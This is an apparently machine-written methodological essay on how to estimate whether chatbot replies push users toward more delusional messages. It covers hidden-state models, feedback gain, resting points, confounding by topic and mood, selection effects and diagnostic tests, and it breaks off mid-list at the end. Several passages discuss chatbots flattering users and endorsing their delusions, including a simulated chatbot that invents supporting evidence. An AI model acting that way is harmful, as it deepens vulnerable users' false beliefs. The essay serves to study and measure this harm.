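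In 1981, David Cox distinguished two kinds of model, observation-driven and parameter-driven. In an observation-driven model, the starting state and the observations determine every later state (*Ergodicity of observation-driven time series models*, 2012). In a parameter-driven model, hidden variables account for the correlation over time, which makes the likelihood harder to calculate (*Parameter-driven models for time series of count data*, 2017).

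The model of delusional conversations is observation-driven. Its states start at zero and have no noise, so the labels and decay rates determine every later value, as in the example with four replies. The only hidden quantities are each person's intercept and slopes, which stay the same across conversations.

Suppose the man with the shop receipts has two long conversations about bus timetables, one after a good night's sleep and one after none. Until someone sends a flagged message, all four states are zero in both conversations, so the model gives his next message the same probability of being delusional in each, even though his messages have become longer and stranger in the second. If he and the chatbot then send several flagged messages in that conversation, the model can attribute the cluster only to influence. It can't separately represent the effect of lost sleep, and without separate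 intercepts for conversations it can't even represent the effect of a topic that stays the same throughout.

A true hidden state could rise before the first flagged message and stay high for hours. A simple version for yes/no labels is

$$x_t = \phi\,x_{t-1} + \eta\,h_{t-1} + \gamma\,a_{t-1} + w_t ,$$
$$\log\frac{\Pr(h_t=1)}{\Pr(h_t=0)} = \alpha_H + x_t ,$$
$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_t=1)}{\Pr(a_t=0)} = \alpha_A + \kappa\,x_t + b_{AH}\,h_t + b_{AA}\,a_{t-1} .$$

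Here $x_t$ is the user's conviction, and $\gamma$ is the effect of the AI's last reply on it. The noise $w_t$ covers lack of sleep, events outside the chat and anything else the labels miss. If $w_t$ and $\eta$ are always zero, $x_t$ equals the AI-to-human term of Mehta and colleagues, with $\phi = e^{-\lambda} = 0.42$ and $\gamma = \beta e^{-\lambda} = 0.53$.

The sketch also separates two things that their human-to-self pathway combines. A user may keep endorsing a delusion because he is still convinced of it ($\phi$), or because stating it has made him more convinced ($\eta$). The name "belief entrenchment" implies the second, but the estimate of self-influence would also be positive for a user whose conviction is steady and unaffected by his own statements.

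The model includes the term $\kappa x_t$ because, as with labelling errors, the chatbot's reply can reflect the user's conviction more accurately than the user's yes/no label does. Without this term, the estimate of $\gamma$ would tend to include the effect of that extra information.

Engineers already use models with this structure for chatbots. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) has one equation for how a user's hidden state changes after the system's last action and another for how the state appears in the user's next message. The model is meant to personalise replies, which only requires useful predictions. Measuring influence is harder because the analyst has to separate the system's effect on the state from everything else that changes it.

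### Data that would identify a hidden user state

A parameter is identifiable if an unlimited amount of data would determine its value. *Identifiability of linear stochastic state-space models with application to ecology* (Barraquand and Gibaud, 2025) shows that the parameters of the simple model at the start of this section are identifiable, even though the state and measurement noise can't be observed separately. State noise carries over from one score to the next, unlike measurement noise, so the correlations between scores at different lags distinguish the two.

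They also give two cases in which no amount of data is enough. In the first, the state noise and the measurement noise are correlated, as when bad weather both slows the growth of an animal population and makes the animals harder to see. In a conversation, a sleepless night could both increase a user's conviction and garble his messages, so that the labeller misses more of the delusional ones. In the second case, ecologists observe only one of two interacting species. Likewise, if a user's fear and conviction affect each other but only conviction is labelled, an analyst can't recover the effect of each on the other without further assumptions.

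Even an identifiable model can give bad estimates from a realistic amount of data. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, simulated series of 100 observations from a simple model like the one above and tried to recover the states. In 29.6% of the simulations, the error in the estimated states was at least 50% larger than it would have been with the true parameters. The estimates were worst when measurement noise exceeded state noise, which is when such models are most useful. Using 500 observations reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Supplying the true amount of measurement noise reduced the share of bad results to 5.0%.

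Most chatbot conversations are far shorter than 100 exchanges, and a yes/no label contains less information than a numerical score. An analyst who wants to fit a hidden user state would therefore need better data than most logs provide:

- **Long, continuous records.** The state should carry over between conversations that are close together in time, instead of resetting at each one.
- **Known labelling errors.** Error rates from messages that people have double-coded can play the part of the known measurement noise in the simulations.
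- **More than one measure of the state.** Users could rate their own conviction every few exchanges, although the question might itself affect them. *Ordinal Outcome State-Space Models for Intensive Longitudinal Data* develops models for ratings of this kind. In real data, it was difficult to estimate how the state changes and how people use the rating scale at the same time, so the paper proposes estimating them in two steps.
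- **Records of likely outside causes.** A watch that measures sleep would replace part of the unexplained noise with a known variable.
- **Replies that vary for reasons unrelated to the user's state.** If the chatbot endorses a delusion exactly when the user sounds convinced, the data can't separate the effect of the endorsement from the conviction that prompted it.

The last requirement is the most important for estimating $\gamma$, and adding a hidden state does not remove it. A flexible state can absorb real influence as well as confounding, just as a flexible background rate can in a Hawkes process. If a chatbot's encouragement makes a user steadily more convinced, a run of positive state noise may fit the user's messages almost as well as a positive $\gamma$. The result is therefore ambiguous if an AI-to-human effect disappears when the analyst adds a hidden state. If the effect remains,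 it is stronger evidence of influence than the original test provided.

A useful next step would be to fit four models to the existing logs, with and without the AI-to-human pathway and with and without state noise. The important comparison is between the two models that include the noise. If the statistic of 3,008 fell to nearly zero in that comparison, the chatbot's labels might have been a proxy for the user's mood. Before fitting the real logs, the analyst should simulate conversations with a known $\gamma$, the same lengths and similar rates of flagged messages, because a model that can't recover $\gamma$ from these won't recover it from the real logs.

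## Testing whether a conversation settles or escalates

A conversation can settle down even if the user and the chatbot each make the other's messages more delusional. The outcome depends on how much of an increase in delusion remains after each cycle of this feedback loop, which an analyst can calculate from a fitted model.

### Gain and resting points

The simplest case is a single score that follows

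$$x_{t+1} = c + g\,x_t .$$

The gain $g$ is the share of a change in one exchange that carries over to the next. With $c = 2$ and $g = 0.5$, a conversation that starts at 10 moves to 7, 5.5 and 4.75 and approaches 4. One that starts at 0 rises toward 4. The value 4 is a fixed point, or resting point, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. In general, the fixed point is $c/(1-g)$.

A resting point is stable if the score returns to it after a disturbance, which happens when $g$ is between −1 and 1. If $g$ is above 1, disturbances grow and the conversation escalates. If $g$ is exactly 1, each disturbance shifts the score permanently, so the score drifts instead of returning to a fixed level.

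With two speakers, the gain combines all four pathways. In the earlier VAR example, where $H_t = 0.5H_{t-1} + 0.2A_{t-1}$ and $A_t = 0.6H_t + 0.3A_{t-1}$, every coefficient is positive, yet each exchange eventually shrinks a disturbance to 71% of its previous size. The AI-to-human coefficient would have to rise from 0.2 to above 0.58 for the conversation to escalate. The PRISM-X estimates imply gains of 0.41 for sycophancy and 0.49 for relationship-seeking, so disturbances fade within a few exchanges.

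In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) in effect measured the gain of the AI side alone. They asked language models a series of questions and recorded whether each answer was, for example, a refusal. If earlier answers don't matter, the probability of refusing again after a refusal and the probability of answering again after an answer add up to 1. Any excess over 1 is the gain. On one set of harmful requests the two probabilities were 0.90 and 0.67, for a gain of 0.57, and the average gain over six datasets was 0.31. However, the researchers had put similar questions next to each other, and these tend to get similar answers even from a model with no memory. Shuffling the questions reduced the carry-over, which would be expected whether it came from earlier answers or from the similarity of neighboring questions.

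### The resting point of the delusion model

The same calculation is possible for the model of delusional conversations. In the latest version of their paper, Mehta and colleagues revise the average human-to-AI slope from 2.57 to 5.68, with a much narrower interval of 4.35 to 7.01. The other averages barely change. With the new slope, a flagged user message adds 1.25 to the log-odds that the chatbot's next reply is flagged, more than twice what a flagged reply adds for the user's next message.

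Let $h$ and $a$ be the shares of user and AI messages that endorse a delusion. If both shares hold steady and each speaker sends one message per exchange, each influence equals its total effect per flagged message times the share of flagged messages. The average parameters then give

$$h = \sigma(-2.98 + 3.00\,h + 0.92\,a), \qquad a = \sigma(-2.57 + 1.61\,h + 4.03\,a),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns log-odds into a probability. To solve the equations, put a guess for $h$ and $a$ into the right-hand sides, use the results as the next guess, and repeat:

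- Starting from 0% for both speakers, the guesses are 5% and 7%, then 6% and 10%, and they settle at 6.4% for the user and 12.2% for the AI.
- Starting from 100%, they are 72% and 96%, then 51% and 92%. After ten rounds they are 9% and 34%, and by round 25 they have reached the same 6.4% and 12.2%.

Because all the influences are positive, every resting point must lie between the end points of these two calculations. Both calculations end at the same point, so there is only one resting point.

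Near this point, one extra flagged AI message leads directly to about 0.43 further flagged AI messages and 0.06 flagged user messages. One extra flagged user message leads directly to about 0.18 further flagged user messages and 0.17 flagged AI messages. As in the Hawkes example, the spectral radius of the matrix of these four numbers measures the overall gain, which is 0.47, well below 1. Most of this gain comes from the AI's influence on itself. Influence that passes from the AI to the user and back multiplies a disturbance by only 0.06 × 0.17, or about 0.01.

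This approximation ignores differences between people. It also ignores random fluctuations, which raise the average when rates are low because a run of flagged messages raises the probability of another by more than a clean run lowers it. Both omissions probably contribute to the actual rates, 15.3% and 28.6%, being more than twice the calculated ones.

Differences between people can change the number of resting points as well as their level:

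| Person | Resting share of flagged user messages | Resting share of flagged AI messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average parameters | 6% | 12% |
| All four slopes half a standard deviation higher | 7% or 30% | 15% or 91% |
| All four slopes one standard deviation higher | 91% | 99% |
| Average slopes, both intercepts one standard deviation higher | 77% | 97% |

These changes are possible because the gain depends on the current rate. A given increase in log-odds changes a probability most when the probability is near 50%. At a rate of 50%, the AI's self-influence alone has a gain of about 1, compared with 0.43 at the average resting point.

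The second row has a tipping point at about 12% for the user and 49% for the AI. A conversation that starts well below it tends to settle at the low level, and one that starts well above it tends to stay high. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. A conversation can still leave the high level, since the model's longest half-life is about 2.5 turns and a short run of harmless messages could end the episode.

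If the four slopes vary independently, as the model assumes, fewer than one person in 100 would be at least half a standard deviation above average on all of them. But the slopes in the second row are also close to the upper ends of the 95% intervals for the average slopes. A single resting point is therefore the best estimate for an average user, but the data don't rule out a second.

### Mechanisms that could produce escalation

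Theoretical models can produce runaway beliefs from much weaker assumptions. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate a user who is initially undecided between a true and a false hypothesis. In each round she states an opinion, choosing the false hypothesis with a probability equal to her current belief in it. With probability $\pi$, the chatbot then reports whatever evidence best supports her opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports a real piece of evidence, which favours the truth 60% of the time. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, but assumes the chatbot is impartial.

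Each reply moves the simulated user's log-odds by 0.41, so 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones take her from 50% to over 99% confidence in the false hypothesis. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of $\pi$. Users almost never reached 99% confidence with an impartial chatbot, but half did with a fully sycophantic one. Even $\pi = 0.1$ raised the rate significantly.

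Their assumptions also imply a tipping point. If $q$ is the user's belief in the false hypothesis, her log-odds move on average in proportion to

$$\pi(2q-1) - 0.2(1-\pi).$$

The first term is the effect of flattery, which pushes the user further toward whichever side she already favours. The second is the pull of honest evidence. With $\pi = 0.5$ the two terms balance at $q = 0.6$, so a user who is more than 60% convinced becomes steadily more certain on average. Below $\pi = 1/6$ there is no tipping point, and only an unlucky run of replies can mislead her.

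Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the number of deluded users but did not prevent delusions, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped. Even with both measures, the risk of delusion was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot once $\pi$ reached 0.2.

The ideal reasoner differs from Mehta and colleagues' estimates largely because of forgetting. An ideal reasoner never forgets evidence, so her log-odds have a gain of 1 before the chatbot adds anything, and agreement pushes the gain higher. In the fitted model, a reply loses half its influence on the user within a turn. But that model describes only what users write, so a user's conviction could keep growing while the share of messages that express it stays the same.

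*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) includes a form of forgetting, in which the user's log-odds return to a baseline without the chatbot. The chatbot pushes the log-odds away from zero with strength $a$, which is its tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's susceptibility to flattery. If the user has no initial leaning, belief has one resting point when $a$ is below a threshold set by how fast the log-odds return to baseline. Above the threshold, belief has two stable resting points, one accurate and one delusional. Reducing either factor to zero would make $a$ zero and leave only one resting point.

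*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proves a related result for a group of 100 people and one AI. A false belief becomes permanent if the people and the AI discount each other's reported beliefs by a factor of less than 10. The theorem leaves out fact-checking and other independent evidence.

These models show that sycophancy can be enough to cause escalation under their assumptions, but they don't estimate how often it does so in real users. Simulated conversations don't either, although they do contain text. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, had GPT-5 nano imitate Reddit users, based on five of each person's posts. Some of these people had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, while matched controls had never posted in those forums. Each simulated user and a chatbot sent each other 17 messages. A classifier then scored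 the simulated user's messages from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language.

The scores rose by about 0.02 per turn for simulated users based on the first group and fell by about 0.01 for the controls, with all three chatbots tested. When the chatbot also received the latest score, the first group's scores fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. This is good evidence that a chatbot's replies can change the course of a simulated user's messages. The evidence that ordinary replies cause the original rise is weaker, because the study has no condition with a neutral or unresponsive partner, and a language model asked to imitate paranoid posts might elaborate on them anyway. The rise was also less consistent without matching, and for GPT-5 it disappeared, with a slope of −0.001.

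In a robustness check with one chatbot, the slope was 0.015 in conversations of 20 turns, 0.020 in those of 34 and 0.023 in those of 50. The scores therefore showed no sign of levelling off over these lengths, although they must eventually level off because they can't exceed 1.

### Drift that levels off and stances that persist

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model's drift from its original instructions usually levels off. They measure drift as the difference between the model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which serves as the reference. In their mathematical model, drift fluctuates around a resting level, and reminders of the goal lower it.

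In one experiment, models had to rewrite a passage for eight turns as three bullet points in an academic tone, while new instructions increasingly conflicted with these rules. In the other, language models played customers dealing with a shop or an airline. In both experiments, divergence fluctuated but did not grow steadily. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations lowered average divergence by 6 to 12% and raised an AI judge's ratings by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

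The evidence for a force that pulls the models back is much weaker. Dongre and colleagues regress each change in divergence on its current level,

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t ,$$

and interpret a negative $b$ as a restoring force. The gain here is $1 + b$. Without reminders, $b$ was −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so the gain was about zero in both cases. Independent random noise around a fixed level would give the same result, with a slope of −1 and half the variance explained, and the regressions explained 49%. For the smaller Llama model with reminders, $b$ was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that the divergence overshoots by more each turn and never settles. The estimated resting level of the larger Llama model also rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

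Chen found nearly the opposite for the stance a chatbot takes toward a user. One set of conversations began with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that made the chatbot present itself as the user's only support. Another set began with a prompt that made the chatbot refer the user to other people. Chen then replaced both prompts with the same generic one and continued with identical neutral messages. The two sets stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. Chen measured the stance on a copy of each conversation, which was then discarded, to avoid disturbing the original.

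Chen disturbed an established stance with further messages. The stance returned when those messages were deleted, but barely recovered when they were left in. This resembles a gain near 1, where the conversation keeps the effect of every push it has received. But it doesn't fit a pure running total, because the stance stopped deepening after about six turns. Two lasting stances also don't prove that there are two resting points, since the chatbot was still reading two different histories.

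Chen's pre-registered test for two resting points in short conversations found only one, and the influence of a single assertion faded by about 80% per turn. This null result is hard to assess because Chen describes the test as driving the stance up and then down, but reports in the limitations section that the downward half was not run. Chen also withdraws an earlier claim to have found two resting points.

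The two papers may be compatible. GPT-4.1 read the same history as the model it was compared with, so a change the history caused in both would partly cancel out of Dongre and colleagues' measure. Neither study included a human user, so neither measures the gain of the complete loop.

### The tests in order

An analyst can start any fitted model from several levels, as in the calculation from 0% and 100%. With a live chatbot, the conversations should begin at clearly different levels of the measured quantity and then receive the same messages. In donated logs, conversations that start high and low usually come from different people, who may have different resting points.

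In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate copies of themselves on 20 topics for 20 turns. The conversations began in a similar region of embedding space, and each model moved toward its own characteristic region. Repeated runs of selected models with different random seeds ended in similar places. The paper also reports a separation score, which divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by one model's own spread. That distance already includes the spread, so the score is always above 1, and finding it above 1 for every model adds no evidence that the models separate.

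**One way to test whether a conversation settles is to disturb it and see whether it recovers.** The disturbed conversation must be compared with undisturbed copies, because language models choose words partly at random. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, repeatedly fed a model its own output and inserted text partway through. With 400 inserted tokens, the highest dose in the main experiment, about 67% of runs ended in a different cluster of texts from their undisturbed copies. But pairs of undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time.

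Recovery also depended on how much of the conversation was in the model's input. When the input included only the last 12,000 characters, 36% of runs given a 400-token disturbance left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end. With the full history, this figure was about 50%, and it rose to 75 to 80% when the disturbance was 1,500 tokens. A conversation may therefore appear to return to a resting point only because the disturbance has dropped out of the model's input.

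In an **up-and-down sweep**, the analyst slowly increases an outside push, such as how strongly scripted user messages endorse a belief, then slowly reduces it. Suppose the share of flagged replies follows $x_{t+1} = \sigma(c + 6x_t)$, where $c$ is the push. As $c$ rises from −4, the share climbs gradually to 21%, then jumps to about 96% when $c$ passes −2.6. As $c$ decreases again, the share stays high until $c$ falls below −3.4. At $c = -3$, the share is 7% on the way up and 93% on the way down.

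A fast sweep can produce such a gap even with one resting point, because the score lags behind the push. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measured the area between the downward and upward paths of an agent's mood score. The area was zero without memory, 4.4 with simple persistence and 21.2 with strong inertia. Holding each level of the push until the score stops changing will close a gap caused by lag, but not one caused by two resting points.

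As in Granger tests, a shared trend can look like feedback. An analyst should therefore check whether adding feedback to a model with a fixed rise in the log-odds per exchange improves its forecasts of new conversations. With a gain above 1, small differences between otherwise similar conversations widen over time, while a common trend raises the log-odds equally in all of them.

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) found that conversation length had almost no effect on the outcome once the regression included the direction the conversation had taken so far. This counts against a direct effect of length, but a long conversation could still do harm by changing that direction.

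The average across conversations can rise even when no conversation escalates. If users with stronger delusions write for longer, their conversations make up a larger share of those still running at exchange 50 than of those at the start, which raises the average. Researchers should therefore estimate the trend from changes within conversations, using the same conversations at the start and end of the comparison.

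## How hidden causes produce false influence

A chatbot that has no effect on a user can still appear to influence him if its replies reflect something about him that the analyst's labels miss, such as fear or lack of sleep. The size of this false influence depends mainly on how much the chatbot can detect in the user's text that the labels leave out.

### An example with no influence

Let $U_t$ be how frightened a user is at exchange $t$, relative to his usual level. Nine-tenths of his fear carries over to the next exchange, and random events supply the rest. The scores of his message and of the AI's reply are

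$$H_t = U_t + e_t, \qquad A_t = U_t + v_t .$$

The AI's score reflects the user's fear because the AI reads his whole message, and his wording reveals the fear. The fear and the two noise terms each have a variance of 1. The user ignores the AI's replies, so the true AI-to-human influence is zero.

An analyst who has only the scores predicts $H_{t+1}$ from $H_t$ and $A_t$. Each predictor has a variance of 2, their covariance is 1, and each has a covariance of 0.9 with $H_{t+1}$. Both therefore get the same coefficient $b$, where $2b + b = 0.9$, so $b$ is 0.30. The AI seems to influence the user as much as his own last message does. A Granger test would need about 90 exchanges to have an 80% chance of detecting this false influence, half as many as for the real influence in the earlier VAR example.

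A full VAR would also give 0.37 for human-to-AI influence and 0.28 for the AI's influence on itself, so all four pathways would look active, although only the human-to-AI one exists. Adding lags doesn't solve the problem. With a long history of both speakers' scores, the coefficient on the AI's last reply falls to 0.19, but its older replies also get positive coefficients, and together they add up to 0.40.

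Now suppose the AI responds only to the human score, so that $A_t = H_t + v_t$, and everything else stays the same. The coefficient on the AI's reply is then exactly zero, and the coefficient on the user's own last score is 0.45. The user is as frightened as before, but the reply no longer contains any information about his fear beyond what is already in $H_t$.

A hidden state therefore creates this bias only if the AI also responds to signs of the state that the analyst hasn't recorded. Since the AI can respond only to its input, an analyst who has that input could in principle remove the bias without measuring the user's fear. But a yes/no label leaves out most of the input. If the analyst adds a second score of the user's text, equal to $U_t$ plus noise with a variance of 1, the false coefficient falls only from 0.30 to 0.23. If the noise has a variance of 0.1, it falls to 0.07.

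### Influence and similarity in social networks

Researchers who study friendships face a harder version of this problem. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine that Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian follows. Joey may have inspired Ian, or they may have become friends because both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing under them. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him.

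Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both who befriends whom and how people behave, observational data generally can't separate influence from similarity without further assumptions. Including everyone's past behavior in the regression doesn't help, and neither does assuming all relationships are linear.

They also simulated 400 people who had a hidden trait and tended to befriend people like themselves, but never influenced anyone. A friend's past behavior still predicted a person's later behavior. The coefficient for this false influence was negative in 4,010 of 5,000 runs, so a hidden cause can also make it look as if a friend's behavior discourages the same behavior in others. The coefficients also tended to differ between the person who named a friend and the friend who was named. Other researchers had taken this kind of asymmetry as evidence of real influence,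 for example in the spread of obesity. Similarly, if AI-to-human influence seems to last longer than human-to-AI influence in chatbot conversations, that difference is not evidence that either is real.

Researchers can avoid this problem by recording either the part of the hidden trait that affects behavior or the part that affects who befriends whom. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) considers full control of this kind generally impossible unless researchers have a lot of say in how data is collected and can gather extremely rich data. The second option is more realistic with a chatbot, where choosing a reply is the equivalent of choosing a friend. A company can store the AI's input, whereas nobody can list everything that made two people friends.

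### When a recorded history is enough

Sequential ignorability can hold for an AI's replies because they depend only on its input and chance. Fresh and Shin's doubts about recorded histories are therefore justified only when the log omits part of the input, the AI's policy differs between people, or the analyst replaces the history with a summary. In practice, at least one of these conditions nearly always holds.

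Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, make a similar assumption to compare language models from usage data. They assume that, given the recorded input and the model, the user's hidden state has no further effect on the output. They consider this natural for a single reply from a system without memory, but say that it generally fails over several rounds. It does fail if the output is a whole conversation, because the user's state affects everything he types, but it can still hold for one reply in the middle of a conversation if the analyst has everything that came before it.

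Hidden instructions can create false influence only if they vary with the user. A developer's system prompt that is the same for everyone can't carry information about one man's fear. But the man with the shop receipts might change his settings on a bad night to tell the chatbot to treat his discoveries as real. The chatbot would then become more encouraging just as he got worse, and if the log left out the settings, his decline would look like an effect of the chatbot's replies.

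A chatbot's memory can also produce false influence. Suppose a user spent yesterday evening discussing bus timetables with a chatbot that has memory. This morning he types only a greeting, and the chatbot brings up the timetables in its first reply. His next message mentions them too, because he is still thinking about them from the night before. In the model of Mehta and colleagues, every influence starts from zero in a new conversation, so the model can only attribute his message to the reply he has just read.

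Companies also change their systems without telling users. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots to score the same presidential actions repeatedly over several weeks. For most of the systems, scores given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, compared with 0.67 to 0.88 points between different systems on the same day. Reordering the questions caused part of the difference over time, but updates and changes in routing may also have contributed. Such a change biases an estimate only if it coincides with a change in the users, which can easily happen by chance in a study of 19 people.

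Even a complete input is hard to use, because long conversations almost never repeat. Fresh and Shin suggest grouping histories by a summary, such as low, medium or high civility, and comparing those within the same group. Coarser groups contain more cases to compare but hide more differences between them, and a single yes/no label is about the coarsest summary possible. Still, a summary can omit many details and be sufficient. If the log contains the whole input, it is enough to group histories by how likely the AI was to endorse the delusion at that point.

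### Topics, trends and the choice of model

The topic of a conversation is probably the most important hidden cause in existing logs. Suppose half of a man's exchanges with an AI are in conversations about his delusion and half are in conversations about cooking. In the conversations about his delusion, 30% of his messages and 55% of the AI's replies endorse it. In the cooking conversations, the figures are 2% and 4%. Within a conversation, whether one message or reply endorses the delusion is independent of whether any other does, so neither the man nor the AI influences the other.

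In one man's conversations with an AI, after he sends a message that does not endorse his delusion, the probability that his next message does is 9% if the AI's reply was harmless and 27% if the reply endorsed the delusion. The AI's endorsement is only a sign that they are talking about the delusion. An intercept for each person doesn't correct for the topic, because all these conversations belong to the same man.

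These invented rates give overall averages of 16% for the user and about 30% for the AI, close to the real rates in the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied. With the same number of user messages, a one-lag likelihood-ratio test would give a statistic of about 6,000, twice theirs. Their model uses more than one earlier message, so the user's own messages could partly account for the topic, and its estimate of the AI's influence would be smaller. But it has no conversation intercepts, and a large test statistic doesn't correct for that omission.

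Topics change how AI systems behave. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analysed 449 sessions in which older adults talked to an AI, and counted the turns where the assistant drifted from its intended task. The odds of drift were 3 to 36 times as high in sessions on physical wellness as in the other types. In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start of the conversation and most common in the later middle. If users also say different things at that stage, for example because they are tired, a regression that leaves out the turn's position can make this shared timing look like influence.

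The same difficulty arises when both speakers are people. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) studied a text-based crisis counselling service in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*. A counsellor may write more positively to a friendly client, who would have been easier to satisfy anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that naive estimates often overstate how much a counsellor's behavior affects the outcome.

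*Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020) reduces this bias by dividing each counsellor's conversations into two interleaved sets and comparing the counsellor's habits in one set with the results in the other, so a friendly client can't affect both sides of the comparison. The associations were generally stronger without the split, as one would expect if the circumstances of individual conversations inflate them. The method works well there because the service assigned clients to counsellors automatically.

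Chatbot users often choose their model. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and rates its summaries highly. Someone who is becoming more convinced of a delusion might similarly move to a model that argues less. More delusional messages would then follow the new model's replies even if those replies had no effect.

### Which replies, conversations and people reach the data

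Selection can create false influence even when the analyst has the AI's complete input, most clearly when users regenerate replies. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in 40% of its replies, regardless of who is asking. Half the users are convinced of the delusion and regenerate the reply once if it doesn't endorse it. The other half keep the first reply. The replies left in the log then endorse the delusion 64% of the time for convinced users and 40% for the rest.

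When users can regenerate replies and choose which to keep, their choices can make the replies seem to influence them. Suppose convinced users write a delusional message next 60% of the time and other users 20% of the time, regardless of the reply. If convinced users account for 62.5% of the endorsements kept and 37.5% of the other replies kept, the log will show delusional messages after 45% of endorsements and 35% of other replies, even though the replies had no effect. Analysing the first reply generated at each point removes this bias because the user didn't choose it, but many logs lack the discarded replies needed to do this.

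The decision to stop chatting can bias an estimate in either direction. Suppose half the users are convinced and write a delusional message 60% of the time, the other half do so 10% of the time, and replies have no effect on this. After an endorsing reply everyone writes again, and 35% of the next messages are delusional. After any other reply:

- If half of the unconvinced users lose interest and leave, 43% of the next messages are delusional, and endorsement seems to protect people.
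- If half of the convinced users leave in annoyance, the figure is 27%, and endorsement seems to harm them.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found signs that conversation length and content are related in the same 19 people's logs. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship. They point out that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use. An analyst can reduce the problem by joining conversations that a user restarted soon after leaving, and by checking which labels predict that a user will leave.

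How participants are selected also matters. Moore and colleagues studied people who reported harm, many of them from a support group, and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. This was sensible for describing severe cases, but someone who became delusional while his chatbot kept disagreeing with him has less reason to blame the chatbot or join the group.

Suppose 100 people would develop a delusion whatever their chatbot wrote, and the chatbot encourages 50 of them. If 40 of those 50 report harm but only 4 of the others do, 91% of the reported cases will involve encouragement. The lag coefficients of Mehta and colleagues compare messages, not people, so this example doesn't apply to them directly. But recruiting people who report harm still favors those whose chatbots became more encouraging as they got worse, and those who respond unusually strongly to encouragement. Even a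 correct estimate for these 19 people could be much too high for ordinary users.

### Why the AI's next reply is not a valid placebo

A common check for hidden causes is to see whether a future treatment "predicts" a present outcome. The future can't affect the present, so a positive result suggests that something else affects both. In a chat log, this would mean testing whether the AI's next reply predicts the user message before it.

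Testing whether the AI's next reply predicts the user's current message is an unreliable check for hidden causes, because the reply answers that message and so will predict it anyway. In the version of the fear example where the AI responds only to the human score, the ordinary lag coefficient is correctly zero. If the analyst adds the AI's next reply to the equation for the user's message, that reply gets a coefficient of 0.61, which would cast doubt on a correct estimate. Using later replies causes the same problem, because the user's message is still in the AI's input.

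*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative control outcome, meaning an outcome that should differ between treatments only if the comparison is biased. The treatment must not affect the outcome, and the outcome must be sensitive to the hidden traits. If the treatment is the AI's next reply, the user's present message meets both conditions but fails as a control because it affects that reply. The paper doesn't have to rule this out, since the researcher chooses the treatment in the experiments it discusses. A reply that the AI could have sent but the user never saw is a better placebo for the user's next message.

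### Diagnostics and what they rule out

**Conversation intercepts** remove the effect of a fixed topic but work less well for a state that changes during the conversation. In the fear example, they reduce the false coefficient from 0.30 to 0.10 when every conversation has seven exchanges, but only to 0.28 when every one has 100. The conversations that Mehta and colleagues studied average 82 messages, and over 90% of messages are in conversations longer than the median of 14. Intercepts would therefore remove the effect of fixed topics in that data, but not the effect of moods that change over an evening. They also introduce Nickell bias in the shorter conversations.

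**Richer text controls** address confounders in anything the AI could have read. The analyst controls for an intensity score of the user's messages, then adds their topic, then embeddings of the last few messages, and checks how the AI's coefficient changes. If it keeps shrinking as the controls improve, better controls would probably shrink it further. If it levels off well above zero, any remaining confounding would come from causes outside the recorded input or features of the text that the controls miss. The controls must come from before the AI's reply, because anything the user writes afterwards may be an effect of it. The analyst should also report how much the AI's replies still vary after similar histories, since estimating their influence requires comparing different replies.

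**Shuffling partners within a topic** estimates how much apparent influence the topic alone can create. The analyst replaces each AI reply with one from the same stage of another conversation on the same topic, ideally with the same user, and refits the model. The user never read the substituted reply at that point, so its coefficient can't be a direct effect on his next message. Shalizi and Thomas describe a similar test by Elwert and Christakis, who used ex-wives as a comparison when studying how a wife's death affects her husband. In the delusion and cooking example, the shuffled replies would predict the user's messages as well as the real ones, which would show that the influence is false. The test can detect false influence from topic and stage, but not from a private mood. In the fear example, the shuffled replies would predict nothing if the user's fear in one conversation is unrelated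 to his fear in another, and the analyst might wrongly take the real replies' false coefficient of 0.30 as genuine.

**Simulation from a no-influence model** can cover several hidden causes at once. Shalizi and Thomas recommend borrowing the idea of neutral models from biology, where researchers simulate evolution without natural selection and check whether the result still looks like adaptation. For a chat log, the steps are:

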